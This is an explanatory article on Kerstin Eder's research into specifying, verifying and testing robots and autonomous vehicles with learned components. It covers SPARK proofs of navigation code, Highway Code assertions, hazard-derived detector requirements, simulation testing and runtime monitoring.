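# Kerstin Eder on assuring the safety of autonomous systems that learn

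## Eder's work, and why learned components are hard to specify

Kerstin Eder is a professor of computer science at the University of Bristol who works on specifying, verifying and testing robots, autonomous vehicles and other systems that act with little human supervision. She heads the university's Trustworthy Systems Laboratory and leads a research theme on robot safety at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Her background is in computational logic. Her 1998 doctoral thesis, listed in the University of Bristol's *Personal profile* of her, was about implementing the declarative programming language Escher. According to the university's staff page, *Professor Kerstin Eder*, she also established chip design verification as a research and teaching subject at Bristol. She has applied methods from the chip industry to robots.

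Eder works in safety assurance, which means producing evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Much of that evidence depends on a specification, which states what the system must and must not do precisely enough that the system can be checked against it. Eder leads the theme *Verification & Validation for Safety in Robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory*. Its web page defines verification as gaining confidence that a system is correct with respect to its specification, and validation as gaining confidence that the system does what people need in the environment where they will use it.

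A delivery robot whose specification requires it to stop for obstacles taller than half a metre can pass verification and still run into a sitting toddler. The fault lies in the specification gap, the difference between what people need and what somebody has written down in checkable form. The gap is much wider for learned components, such as image classifiers, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than explicit programming.

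### The chain from requirements to code

Eder's slides *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, for a talk from 2018 or later, present traditional development as a series of steps. User requirements lead to a high-level specification, engineers turn that into a design (often in Simulink, a tool for modelling control systems), and programmers or code generators turn the design into code. Each level serves as the specification for the one below it, so an engineer can check each step separately and tell a design flaw from a coding bug.

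Her example at the design level is stability. A stable controller brings a system back to rest after a disturbance, and control theory expresses this as algebraic conditions. Suppose the state of the system at step k is x(k) = (A − BK)x(k−1), where K is the controller's gain. The engineer looks for a positive definite matrix P, so that V = xᵀPx behaves like stored energy. If P − (A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) is also positive definite, V shrinks at every step and the system settles. The engineer can add both conditions to the design as assertions, which are machine-readable conditions that a computer checks while a system or simulation runs. An automatic theorem prover can also try to prove the underlying algebra.

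Eder's main evidence for the last link, from design to code, is a case study. In *Verification and testing of mobile robot navigation algorithms* (2014), Trojanek and Eder took three open-source programs that steer a robot towards a goal around obstacles. They deliberately chose stable code that others assumed was well tested, all of it from Player/Stage, once the standard software platform in mobile robotics research. They translated about 2,800 lines of C and C++ by hand into about 3,500 lines of SPARK, a subset of the language Ada that excludes pointers, dynamic memory allocation and concurrency. Eder calls this approach "Design for Verification", which means choosing a system's structure, language and interfaces so that engineers can check it. A SPARK tool generates a proof obligation for every operation that might fail at run time, and automatic provers try to discharge it.

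Trojanek and Eder found bugs before they began any proof, by running the translated code in simulation with run-time checks switched on. One program, VFH+, read element −1 of an array every time it started. The original C version raised no error and probably read whatever was in neighbouring memory. VFH+ also called mathematical functions with arguments outside their domains. Another program, SND, computed "not a number" each time the robot reached its goal. The domain errors and the invalid number never affected the robot's final velocity commands, which may explain why they remained in the code for years. The third program, ND, showed no run-time errors, though its coding style made it the hardest to prove.

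| Program | Proof obligations | Proved automatically | Share | Running time relative to C/C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFH+ | 748 | 701 | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| ND | 540 | 483 | 89.4% | 1.0 |
| SND | 375 | 366 | 97.6% | 2.7 |

The running times are for SPARK with its run-time checks off and the C mathematical library in use; with checks on, the programs ran about four times slower than the originals. Eder's slides correctly give the proof result as "up to 97%", but her abstract for the same talk omits the "up to", and 97% is true only of SND. Across all three programs, the provers discharged 1,550 of 1,663 obligations, or 93%. Her description of the performance as comparable is more accurate for ND than for SND.

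Of SND's nine leftovers, three concerned relationships between trigonometric functions, and Trojanek and Eder checked those with pen and paper. Two exposed the original programmers' hidden assumptions about relationships between the algorithm's parameters. A larger limitation affects all the figures because the two researchers assumed, to keep the proofs tractable, that floating-point arithmetic is exact and never overflows. Both the paper and the slides state this assumption.

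Even so, the study is good evidence that the chain can work. It worked because the specification took almost no effort to write. "Never read outside an array" and "never take the square root of a negative number" apply to any program. Nobody had to define good navigation, so a robot could meet all of these requirements and still drive into a wall.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

The user requirement for a car's pedestrian detector, that it notice people in the road, is easy to state. The next step should be a specification that gives the right answer for any camera image, but nobody can write one. A single high-definition frame holds more than six million colour values, and no engineer has a rule over those values that separates a person from a postbox. So the team collects images, people label them, and an algorithm fits a function to the labelled set.

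Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) set this out formally in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The training set consists of pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the labels are assumed to come from an unknown function f, and learning produces a function h that approximates f. Verification would mean comparing h with f, but the team has only the values of f at the n training points, which it has already used to build h.

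Learned components also break the middle of the chain. In the stability example, an engineer can explain how the gain K helps meet the requirement. A network's weights come from an optimisation that lowers an average error, and in general no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The code at the bottom of the chain is the easy part. A classifier is mostly multiplication and addition over fixed-size arrays, so the SPARK approach might suit it rather well, but even a complete proof of run-time safety would not show whether the classifier can detect cyclists.

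Teams usually fall back on a test set, labelled images they kept out of training. This gives them real information, but if the people who gathered the training images never photographed a wheelchair user, the test images probably lack one too. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS warned of a "specification paradox" in *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023): a team that uses data to learn behaviour it cannot specify must still define when that behaviour is safe, and may use data from the same distribution to do so.

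There is one property that researchers can write down without knowing f. If x is an image with a known label, then every image x′ that differs from it by no more than some small ε should get the same label:

h(x′) = h(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A network is locally robust if very small changes to an input do not alter its output. Training does not guarantee this. Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, recall the discovery that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could alter the output of even the most accurate networks. Local robustness is a proper specification that can be formally verified, by mathematical proof or exhaustive search of a model, but it is narrow. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call the approach "data as specification". They found that the verified neighbourhoods,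 which cover the images a team already has and slight variations of each, were too small to allow verification of test images.

Eder is not alone in treating specification as the weak point. Seshia, Desai and colleagues had already observed in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that verifying a network is most meaningful when the formal specification is good, and Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Guy Katz titled a research project *Neural network verification in search of the missing spec*. In her slides, Eder lists specification first among the challenges for robots and autonomous systems. She writes that "Specification is essential to perform V&V" (verification and validation) and describes such specifications as "flexible, vague and probabilistic".

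### *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*

The longer argument appears in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), which *Communications of the ACM* published in 2024. The article has fifteen authors, including psychologists and a sociologist, with Eder listed last. It grew out of a September 2021 workshop within the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, so its positions are those of the group rather than of Eder personally. Its premise is that proof, monitoring and testing all need a specification, but the requirements for machine learning are often optimisation and efficiency measures with little connection to what stakeholders need.

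The authors sort autonomous systems by how many machines act and whether people work with them. A single machine might be a self-driving car or a drone, and it is difficult to specify what the drone should do in situations beyond its training. A swarm of robots is difficult because engineers can specify each robot conventionally, but the behaviour that matters emerges from all of them together. When one machine assists a person, as in medical diagnosis, the relevant expertise may never have been written down. In disaster relief, where several machines work with several people, the specification has to cover social, legal and ethical norms as well as function.

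Driving is the most concrete example. The authors write that acceptable driving behaviour has no machine-readable specification. The Highway Code was written for people. Under Rule 163, drivers who have overtaken should return to the left promptly without cutting in. Any learner can see roughly what that means, but a computer needs a distance, which depends on speeds, road and weather. Human drivers get the missing detail from lessons, which spend much of their time on special cases, and from a licensing test that checks whether candidates interpret the rules alike. Safe driving also depends on other road users. Whether a car may pull out without forcing another driver to slow down depends on what that driver does next, and an assumption about this can turn out false.

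The article lists ten intellectual challenges. Some concern people: how to specify human behaviour, how to treat the social side of security, and what counts as an explanation and for whom. Others concern systems and specifications that change in use. The sharpest passages on learned components are about requirements that exist only as examples. For instance, the only specification for a diagnostic system may be a radiologist's label on each scan, without the reasons for it. Fairness, by contrast, has many definitions, and some conflict so that no system can satisfy them all.

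A specification can be incomplete because people fill in obvious assumptions without noticing. For example, an engineer specifies that a warehouse robot must never hit a wall and asks a tool to construct a controller automatically. The tool finds that no such controller exists, because nothing in the specification rules out walls that move and hit the robot. Once the engineer adds that walls stay put, the result changes. Another example in the paper is an automated car in a market square full of wandering pedestrians. A specification that covers only safety favours a car that never moves. The safest policy is to wait until the way is completely clear, which could take all day, while creeping forward makes progress but adds some risk.

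The article surveys problems and reports no experiment, so its evidence is the considered judgement of people who work on those problems within a single research programme. It deliberately leaves the question of how to formalise such specifications for later. Its authors also acknowledge that none of the difficulties is unique to autonomous systems, although autonomy makes them worse.

### Turning the Highway Code into assertions

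Eder and colleagues had already tried to write part of the missing specification. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) translates Highway Code rules into database queries over a record of where every vehicle was at each moment. The paper distinguishes four kinds of assertion. An invariant must hold at every time step, an execution condition at one reference moment, a pre-condition in the period before that moment, and a post-condition in the period after it.

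The two-second gap, which the Code recommends between vehicles on fast roads, looks like an ideal candidate. With distance in metres and speed in metres per second, it becomes an invariant:

gap ≥ 2 × speed

At 30 m/s (about 67 mph), the car must stay at least 60 m behind the vehicle in front. A computer can check this as often as needed.

Now let it rain. The Code's advice is at least to double the gap on wet roads, so the assertion needs another input, and somebody has to decide how damp a road must be before 60 m becomes 120 m. Dry roads raise a question too. The Code also has a table of typical stopping distances, to which Harper and colleagues fitted a formula, with speed v in miles per hour:

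stopping distance = 0.300v + 0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²

At 30 m/s this gives about 87 m, well over the 60 m that the assertion requires. The two measures agree at around 40 mph and diverge above that speed. A two-second gap is usually enough if the vehicle ahead brakes like an ordinary car, but not if it hits something and stops instantly. Either measure is defensible, so an engineer has to choose between them as part of writing the specification.

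Next, another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 25 m. The assertion fails at once, although the automated car has done nothing wrong. The engineer wants something closer to a post-condition, which would require the car to restore the gap within a certain time after a cut-in. If the automated car slows to 28 m/s while the other car stays at 30 m/s, it needs about 15 seconds to restore a two-second gap. The two-second rule includes no time limit for judging whether 15 seconds is acceptable, and braking harder might endanger whoever is behind.

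The worst omission is that the assertion assumes the gap is known, when in a real car a learned component often estimates it. Harper and colleagues estimated distance from video, treating it as inversely proportional to the pixel width of the box that an object detector draws around a vehicle. If the box is 10% too narrow, a true gap of 55 m is estimated as 61 m and the car passes a check it should fail. If the detector misses the vehicle, a naive check has no gap to measure and also passes. The team saw a mild version of this in footage of a human driver's aborted overtake. Their checks correctly switched to "fail" when an oncoming car came into view, then went back to "pass" for a few frames because light rain had degraded the picture and the car was still small.

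Translating the rules into assertions took a lot of human interpretation. One rule could need five to ten assertions, and the Code has several hundred rules. Some clauses can't be translated this way at all, such as the advice not to assume that one can follow another overtaking vehicle, because they concern a driver's reasoning and not any visible behaviour. Rule 163 warns against getting "too close" before overtaking, so the team had to quantify this and chose the stopping distance. To define a "sufficiently clear" road under Rule 162, they had to model the whole manoeuvre. Manual review was the only practical way to check that an assertion kept the rule's meaning.

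Their simulated overtakes show how much such choices can affect the verdict. In three runs at 25 mph, the oncoming car was 76, 58 or 36 m away when the overtaking car crossed the centre line. The first run was safe, the second ended with the cars within a metre of each other, and the third was a head-on collision. The testers treated the overtaking car's plans as unknown, so they judged each run under three assumed driving styles. Under the "relaxed" style, even the safe run failed. Under the "nominal" style, which matched what the car really did, the verdict was right each time. Under the "aggressive" style, which needs only 40 m, the near miss passed. The team presents these three runs on a straight road as a demonstration, but the point about intent would hold in a larger trial.

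A later paper, *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022), applied the technique to Rule 170. It also gave a reason for checking assertions together, which is that a design may satisfy each rule in isolation but not all of them in the same scene.

### Deriving requirements from hazards

Assertions of this kind apply to the whole vehicle, whatever is inside it, so they give the team that trains the detector no target of its own. Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, offer a method for setting one, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It starts from what could go wrong with the vehicle and derives what the learned component must do. If a team can work out how often the car may safely miss a stop sign, it doesn't have to define a stop sign in pixels.

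In their worked example, missing a stop sign could cause a collision, so the team first decides how many misses per 1,000 miles are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that figure by the number of signs the car will meet gives a permitted probability of missing any one of them. The camera's frame rate and the car's decision software determine how many frames must contain a detection, and braking performance determines how early the detections must come. The resulting requirement is that the detector shall correctly locate a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames in which one exists within 80 m. Two further requirements limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 m.

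The team then translates these into machine learning terms. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that accounts for missed signs, false alarms and how accurately signs are located. It must keep that score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. In further stages, the team sets requirements for the training data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. All of this goes into a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim.

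This repairs much of the chain. The detector now has a specification that does not come from its training set, and a tester can find that the detector fails to meet it. Anyone who doubts the 95% can trace it back to the hazard and dispute a particular step. This convincingly answers the suggestion that learned components have nothing to verify against.

If a team applies the 95% to all frames pooled together, a detector could comply while completely missing one sign in twenty, which is a very different hazard from losing an occasional frame of every sign. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate just under 1% permits a phantom stop sign roughly every three seconds, so the requirement is safe only if the decision software filters out these false detections. A detector could also make up for missed signs in its precision score by raising fewer false alarms. Paterson and colleagues therefore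 require the team to justify the threshold by showing that the three original requirements hold.

Other steps depend entirely on human judgement. Somebody must decide what miss rate society will accept. Domain experts choose which conditions matter and over what range, and the six conditions in the example give 1,728 combinations without including snow. Expert review and simulation are the two usual ways to confirm that the machine-learning requirements preserve the original safety intent. The whole derivation assumes a complete description of the environment in which the car will operate, and Paterson and colleagues say that how to assure this completeness is a subject of ongoing research. The derivation makes the specification gap smaller and easier to inspect, but the gap remains for any condition missing from the list.

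York and Bristol researchers have also collaborated. Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote AMLAS, worked with Bristol researchers on a method for robot swarms. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes that method. AMLAS is aimed mainly at components that learn offline from labelled examples and finish learning before the vehicle goes into service.

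## Testing in simulation, and the case for verification engineers

Once an assurance team has a measurable requirement, like the one for the stop-sign detector, it has to decide where to test it. In her slides, Eder describes experiments with robots as "expensive" and "unsafe". The danger matters most when people are involved, since it would be irresponsible to use volunteers to test whether a robot crushes fingers.

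Proof has a different problem, which is that a robot runs many programs and devices at once and its behaviour also depends on the people and objects around it. The University of Liverpool's *Panel on Research Challenges for Agent Verification* (2015) records that Eder raised this at a workshop by quoting Yaron Kashai of the chip-design software company Cadence. Kashai said that model checking, the exhaustive search of a model for violations of a property, works best on well-defined models of moderate size, and that "Most of the world is thus not covered."

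Eder therefore relies heavily on simulation-based testing, in which a robot's control code runs in a simulated environment and engineers judge how the robot behaves. A simulation can include far more detail than a model checker can handle, and failures don't injure anyone. But it can't cover every situation, so its value depends on which tests the engineers run.

### Coverage-driven verification

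Chip designers met this problem first and developed coverage-driven verification, which steers testing by measuring how much of the code, the requirements or the possible situations the tests have exercised so far. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015), with Eder as last author, applied the method to robots that work directly with people.

The method needs a testbench with four parts. A test generator produces a script for the robot's surroundings, such as "the person asks for the object, then looks away". A driver turns each step of the script into the signals and movements that the robot's sensors would pick up. A checker, made of assertions that run alongside the robot's code, records whether the robot met each requirement. A coverage collector logs which lines of code ran and which assertions had anything to check.

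Engineers then look for holes in the coverage and try to fill them. They can run more random tests, add constraints that push the generator towards the hole, derive tests from a formal model or, as a last resort, write a test by hand. A hole does not always call for another test, because the cause may be a bug in the robot, a badly written requirement or a testbench that cannot produce the situation. Researchers have tried to automate this feedback with machine learning, but Araiza-Illan and colleagues considered automation hard in practice and expected engineers to keep doing much of the work.

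### The handover study

Their test case was a humanoid torso called BERT2, which hands objects to a person as the two assemble a table. The robot picks up an object, holds it out and reads three sensors, which indicate whether the person is pulling on the object, has a hand near it and is looking at it. It should let go only if all three readings are positive. The team ran the robot's control program, about 200 statements of Python, unmodified in a physics simulator.

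They generated tests in three ways. The first produced 100 random sequences of human actions. The second did the same, but each sequence had to begin by activating the robot correctly. For the third, they built a formal model of the handover and used a model checker to produce an example run relevant to each of four requirements. They then deleted the robot's steps from each run, leaving a script for the simulated person, which gave four tests. The table shows how many tests led to a completed check of each requirement.

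| Requirement | 100 random tests | 100 constrained tests | 4 model-based tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the object if all sensors show the person is ready | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Keep hold of it if any sensor shows otherwise | 33 | 87 | 1 |
| Decide within the time limit | 33 | 87 | 4 |
| Always time out, release or decide not to release | 98 | 98 | 4 |
| Never close the gripper when the person's hand is too close | 46 | 93 | 4 |

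The robot passed every completed check. But none of the 200 random tests reached a release, and the code that opens the gripper never ran. A robot that could not let go would have produced the same results. Four tests aimed at the requirements covered the behaviour the random tests had missed.

The random tests were still useful because they exposed a case the engineers had not anticipated. In two of every hundred, the simulated person activated the robot so late that the simulation ended before the checker could reach a verdict on the fourth requirement. The model-based tests could not show this because they all followed the expected protocol. A follow-up paper, *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015), also found that exploratory and targeted tests complement each other.

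The simulated person in the original study was a floating head and hand, and the team assumed perfect sensors. The program followed fixed rules, with no learned component. The study therefore shows that the chip industry's method works on robot code, but not how well it works on a classifier.

### Simulated people with plans

Random scripts simulate co-workers poorly, because real people respond to what the robot does. Eder writes in her slides that "the testing environment needs to reflect the agency your robot will meet". Her group therefore modelled the person, the sensors and the robot as belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that hold a set of facts (beliefs) and goals (desires), and choose plans (intentions) to suit both. An additional agent gives the others beliefs, for example that the person is bored or wants four table legs. The resulting interaction becomes a test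 script.

In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) had 38 possible beliefs for the table task, which gave 2³⁸ subsets, or about 275 billion. Most of these produce uninteresting tests. They compared choosing subsets by hand, choosing them at random, and finding them with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm received a large reward when a subset led the agents to run the highest measured share of their plans, a small reward when it came close, and a penalty when coverage was poor. It settled after about 300 rounds, which took three hours. All three approaches produced tests that reached the highest possible code coverage. They conclude that the learning approach "clearly outperforms" existing ones, which is fair for the labour it saves. However, on the difficult requirement to release a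 leg when the person is ready, 91 of 138 hand-chosen tests produced a check, compared with 24 of 134 learned ones.

A second paper, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, compared agents with model checking and with plain random scripts, using 160 tests of each kind. The agent model took about 6 hours to build and the model checker's about 10.5. Agent-generated tests reached 92% code coverage, the maximum that any of the tests achieved. The tests also broke four of the six requirements:

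| Requirement broken | Random | Model checking | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or discard the leg in time | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg when the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep hold of the leg when the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Never close the gripper near the person's hand | 31 | 2 | 4 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues call the agent-generated tests the most effective at finding violations, because only they broke the third requirement in the table. That claim rests on two tests out of 160. They also trace the first three kinds of failure to a single cause, the robot sometimes taking too long to decide, which all three sets of tests exposed. The most dangerous fault was the gripper closing near a hand, and the random scripts found it far more often than either of the more sophisticated methods. The robot failed 31 of the 64 random tests that checked for it, probably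 because a simulated person acting at random puts a hand where a sensible one wouldn't. The earlier agent study has the same pattern, with 20 failures in 36 checks for random scripts and 11 in 132 for the learned tests. So tests with high coverage aren't necessarily the best at finding faults, and a team that replaced its random tests with rational agents would have lost its best way to find the gripper fault.

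### Whether a simulated test repeats

If a simulated car hits a pedestrian in one run and misses in the next with nothing changed, engineers can neither trust the first result nor debug it. Many driving simulators are built on video-game engines, whose makers care more about smooth play than exact repetition. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, including Eder, measured this variation in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal Engine.

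They set up six scenes at a T-junction with cars and pedestrians on fixed paths, some of which ended in a collision, and ran each scene 1,000 times. They logged all positions every tenth of a second and calculated how far the positions spread around their average. Their limit for this spread was 1 cm. A limit of a metre would be useless because it could not distinguish a collision from a near miss.

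| Scene | Largest deviation, no restrictions | Largest deviation, with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Car hits pedestrian | 59 cm | effectively zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without collision | effectively zero | effectively zero |

The team recommends keeping the computer's processors at or below 75% of capacity and discarding everything after a collision. About five seconds after the accident in the worst scene, a second car that had no part in it also began to wander. Engine settings meant to make behaviour more deterministic made no significant difference in the team's preliminary tests. The 75% figure applies to one computer and one version of the software, so Chance and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the limit on other systems.

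Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, someone who did only 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no problem, so the team reports the largest deviation rather than the average.

The large errors came after collisions, when a safety test has usually already been passed or failed, so the results are less alarming than the 59 cm figure suggests. Deviations of 3 to 7 cm on a busy machine could still turn a narrow pass into a fail. The study did not include the automated car's own software. Chance and colleagues advise engineers to treat any machine learning modules as a separate source of variation and test them accordingly.

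A simulator can also give the same result every time and still be wrong. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, which they measured, from accuracy, which is how closely the simulation matches the real world. The shortfall in accuracy is known as the reality gap, and it affects learned components most. A rule-based controller receives a distance as a number, whether from a simulator or a radar. An image classifier receives pixels, and rendered rain may differ from real rain in ways that affect the classifier but that a human reviewer would not notice. Some researchers doubt that the gap can ever close completely. One speaker listed on the *Keynote Speakers* (2026) page of AISoLA, a computer science conference, argues that the real world holds information that nobody can represent digitally, so even a robot may have to get on a bicycle to learn to ride one. The argument comes with no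 measurement of the gap's size for any particular system.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose, as an illustration, that a car completes 3,000 simulated tests without a failure. If its true failure rate per test is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

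The team can then say that the car fails in at most about 0.1% of tests. If each test represents one journey, this still allows one failure every thousand journeys. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

Even the 0.1% holds only if the team draws its tests independently from the conditions that the car will really meet. Coverage-driven testing deliberately targets situations that earlier tests missed, which makes rare events common and each test dependent on the ones before it. Failure counts are also unreliable estimates of how often a system will fail in use. In a second scenario from the 2016 comparison, a home-care robot shared a flat with a small dog, and 38 of 50 agent-generated tests broke a requirement not to stand still for long, mostly because the robot collided with the dog, fell over and stayed down. This doesn't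 mean that the robot would get stuck in three-quarters of homes. A team that wants a failure rate needs a separate sample, perhaps based on recorded traffic, besides the tests it uses to find faults.

Tests can also give a guarantee without statistics. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) propose "complete" test suites for individual software modules. A suite is complete if every correct program passes all its tests and every faulty program fails at least one. Passing the suite then amounts to a proof of correctness, provided certain assumptions about the program hold.

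Their example is the controller of an autonomous freight train, which receives positions, speeds and warnings and commands the engine to accelerate, coast or brake. The inputs can take infinitely many values, so the engineer first groups those that should lead to the same behaviour. The controller slows the train to 8 m/s whenever its confidence in the train's position drops below 0.9, so one value below 0.9 can stand for others that call for the same response. The engineer can then reduce the controller's model to a finite state machine, a diagram of states and the transitions between them. Established methods generate a complete test suite for the diagram, and the engineer turns each abstract test back into real input values.

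The assumptions limit how many states the program may have and how its conditions and outputs may be wrong. If a programmer left in a counter that releases the brakes on the 10,000th cycle, for example, a suite of shorter tests would never reach that cycle. But the counter needs thousands of extra states, so a limit on states rules it out. Eder and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical software must have the source code available for analysis, so they can check these assumptions by inspecting it.

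The approach is a proposal from a position paper, and its proofs cover only individual modules. For the whole train, the authors recommend tests that agents steer while the tests are running. Most would take place in simulation and some on the real train, with a formal criterion for how many are enough. The authors add that developers must justify treating a simulator as a trustworthy replica before a regulator gives credit for the results.

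The proof would not cover a learned component that detects obstacles. In the train's model, an obstacle is a single input that is either 0 or 1. At the example's top speed of 22 m/s and braking rate of 1 m/s², the train needs 242 m to stop, so something has to detect a person on the track from at least that far away. If an image classifier does this job and misses the person, even a perfectly verified controller will continue at full speed. The team also couldn't easily build a complete test suite for the classifier, because they would have to sort all possible images into groups that should get the same answer, and nobody can write that specification.

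### The case for verification engineers

In her slides, Eder urges her audience to "learn from areas where verification is more mature" and describes coverage-driven verification as well established in microelectronics. Advising AI developers to bring in verification engineers would be a natural extension of this and consistent with her own career, but the slides don't give that advice, and there is no known talk or article in which she gives it outright.

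People around Eder have come closer to saying this. Foretellix's *Impressions from the robotics world* (2016), a blog post from a company that applies chip-verification ideas to autonomous vehicles, complained that robot verification was mostly manual and not yet a discipline, and joked that this would keep verification people busy. The post thanks Eder for reviewing it, though that doesn't mean she shared its opinions. Her Bristol colleagues Shrinah and Masamba presented *Dynamic Testing for the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2018) at Verification Futures, a conference for chip engineers. The talk listed safety assurance and the definition of coverage metrics among the open challenges. An early programme for the 2025 conference, from the engineering company Tessolve (2025), lists Eder in a session called "AI in DV", or design verification, which covers the reverse, using AI to help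 check chips.

Other researchers supply some evidence of need. In *Verification of autonomous systems*, Redfield, Olszewska and colleagues, including Michael Fisher, call verification a bottleneck that keeps autonomous systems in the laboratory, and say that it is underfunded and understudied. In *Abstract Domains for Machine Learning Verification*, Urban observes that much of the formal verification of machine learning has been developed with little input from the machine learning community. There is less evidence on what companies do. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues surveyed practitioners about their methods, including verification. Of 129 respondents, 110 got past the first question, and some of those qualified because they used model-based software engineering, not because they worked on autonomy. The survey ran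 from April to June 2019, so it describes the industry as it was seven years ago. The researchers are repeating the survey.

Several of a chip engineer's habits would carry over to learned components with little change. One is refusing to count a requirement as passed when no test has checked it, which is the lesson of the handover study. Another is listing combinations of conditions and recording which ones the tests have reached. The York stop-sign example already provides such a list, with its combinations of weather, light and damage. The engineer would still have to choose the right measure of coverage. Code coverage, which is common in software testing, is almost worthless for a neural network because classifying a single image runs nearly all of the code.

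The checker is harder to carry over because it needs the right answer to compare against. Simulation solves part of this specification problem. The simulator places the pedestrian in the road, so the checker can compare the detector's output with the pedestrian's true position. But the result applies to rendered pedestrians and may not hold for real ones, a problem known as the reality gap. Chip engineers have little practice with this gap because they simulate the same logical description from which software later generates the circuit. Simulators also can't supply the right answer where people disagree about it, such as how boldly a car should creep through a crowded market square.

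Chip verification is also less settled than outsiders may imagine, even though it usually has a specification to work from. Bartley (2023), in *Verification Futures Austin 2023*, tallied the challenges that more than 30 experts had presented at the conference over twelve years. Complexity, debugging and resources led with 12 mentions each, and completeness, or knowing when testing is finished, had 10. Geden (2024), in *Autonomous Verification*, attributed half of chip redesigns to functional or logic bugs.

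According to the University of Bristol page for a project that Eder leads, traditional systems have "crisp" specifications, while systems with evolving functionality, whose behaviour changes after deployment, need flexible and adaptive ones. Araiza-Illan and colleagues computed all of their tests before each simulation began, but they expected that robots that learn and adapt would need tests generated while the robot runs.

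## Checking systems that change after deployment

Evidence from before release goes out of date if a machine keeps changing. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a mobility device for a disabled child. As the child's movement and perception develop, the amount and kind of help the child needs change, so the device has to adapt. Tests from January may not describe the device or the child very well by December.

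Most development processes assume that engineers can specify the requirements completely before a system enters service. Existing standards mostly follow the traditional sequence from requirements to code, with testing before deployment. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that this approach is unlikely to suit swarms or machines that learn from experience, and they want standards that "allow continuous certification at runtime".

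Eder makes a similar argument in an undated statement for the TAS Functionality Node, the Bristol project on evolving functionality. Along with adaptive specifications, she puts the "development, validation and maintenance of verifiable models" at the core of the research. The models would serve as reference points for verification at design time and for decisions at runtime. The freight train's state machine could serve both purposes, since engineers can test the controller against it before release and a monitor can compare the train's commands with it in service. But if engineers update the controller without updating the model, the monitor will check the train's commands against an outdated model.

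The phrase "continuous verification and validation" comes from *Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2019), by other writers. Eder's slides use neither "continuous" nor "lifelong". *CyRes* (Maple, Davies and colleagues, 2020), which she co-authored, uses a closer term, "whole-life methodology", for its method of keeping connected vehicles working through cyberattacks. Her own short paper, also called *CyRes* (Eder, 2021), describes runtime verification, which checks a system against a specification while it operates, as a source of mature methods for this purpose.

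### From a warning to a new release

In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) recommend updating and reassessing a system that lacks evidence. If a system passes but can adapt, or still carries some risk, they recommend monitoring it in service. Combined with CyRes, this gives a six-step cycle: monitor, detect a departure, fall back, update, re-verify and release. For example, a car with the York stop-sign detector might encounter snow for the first time, a condition missing from its requirements.

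Monitoring needs a specification that a computer can check using the onboard sensors. The right answer is available in simulation but not on the road, a problem that Chance and colleagues call unresolved. If a detector misses a stop sign, it produces no output for the monitor to check. A map of known stop signs would help, but it would not show new ones.

The monitor must then detect a broken requirement, such as crossing a stop line at speed, or conditions that the team never tested. To recognise untested conditions, it needs a record of the tested ones and a measure of how far the current images differ from them. If the limit on that difference is too low, the monitor will flag every rain shower as untested, and if it is too high, the monitor will mistake untested snow for tested fog. The requirements may also change as the system evolves. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems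 with Changing Requirements* (Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem.

Falling back means switching to a simpler behaviour that the team has already shown to be safe, such as driving slowly to the roadside. The safety evidence has to cover the conditions in which the car will use this behaviour. If the manoeuvre relies on the same snow-covered camera as the detector, it may fail too. Stopping in a motorway lane could also be worse than carrying on.

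An update needs a correct diagnosis and correctly labelled examples. In CyRes, on-board diagnostics and simulation help operators understand the problem and test responses before deploying one. Without this step, a team might retrain the detector on snow when the problem was a dirty lens.

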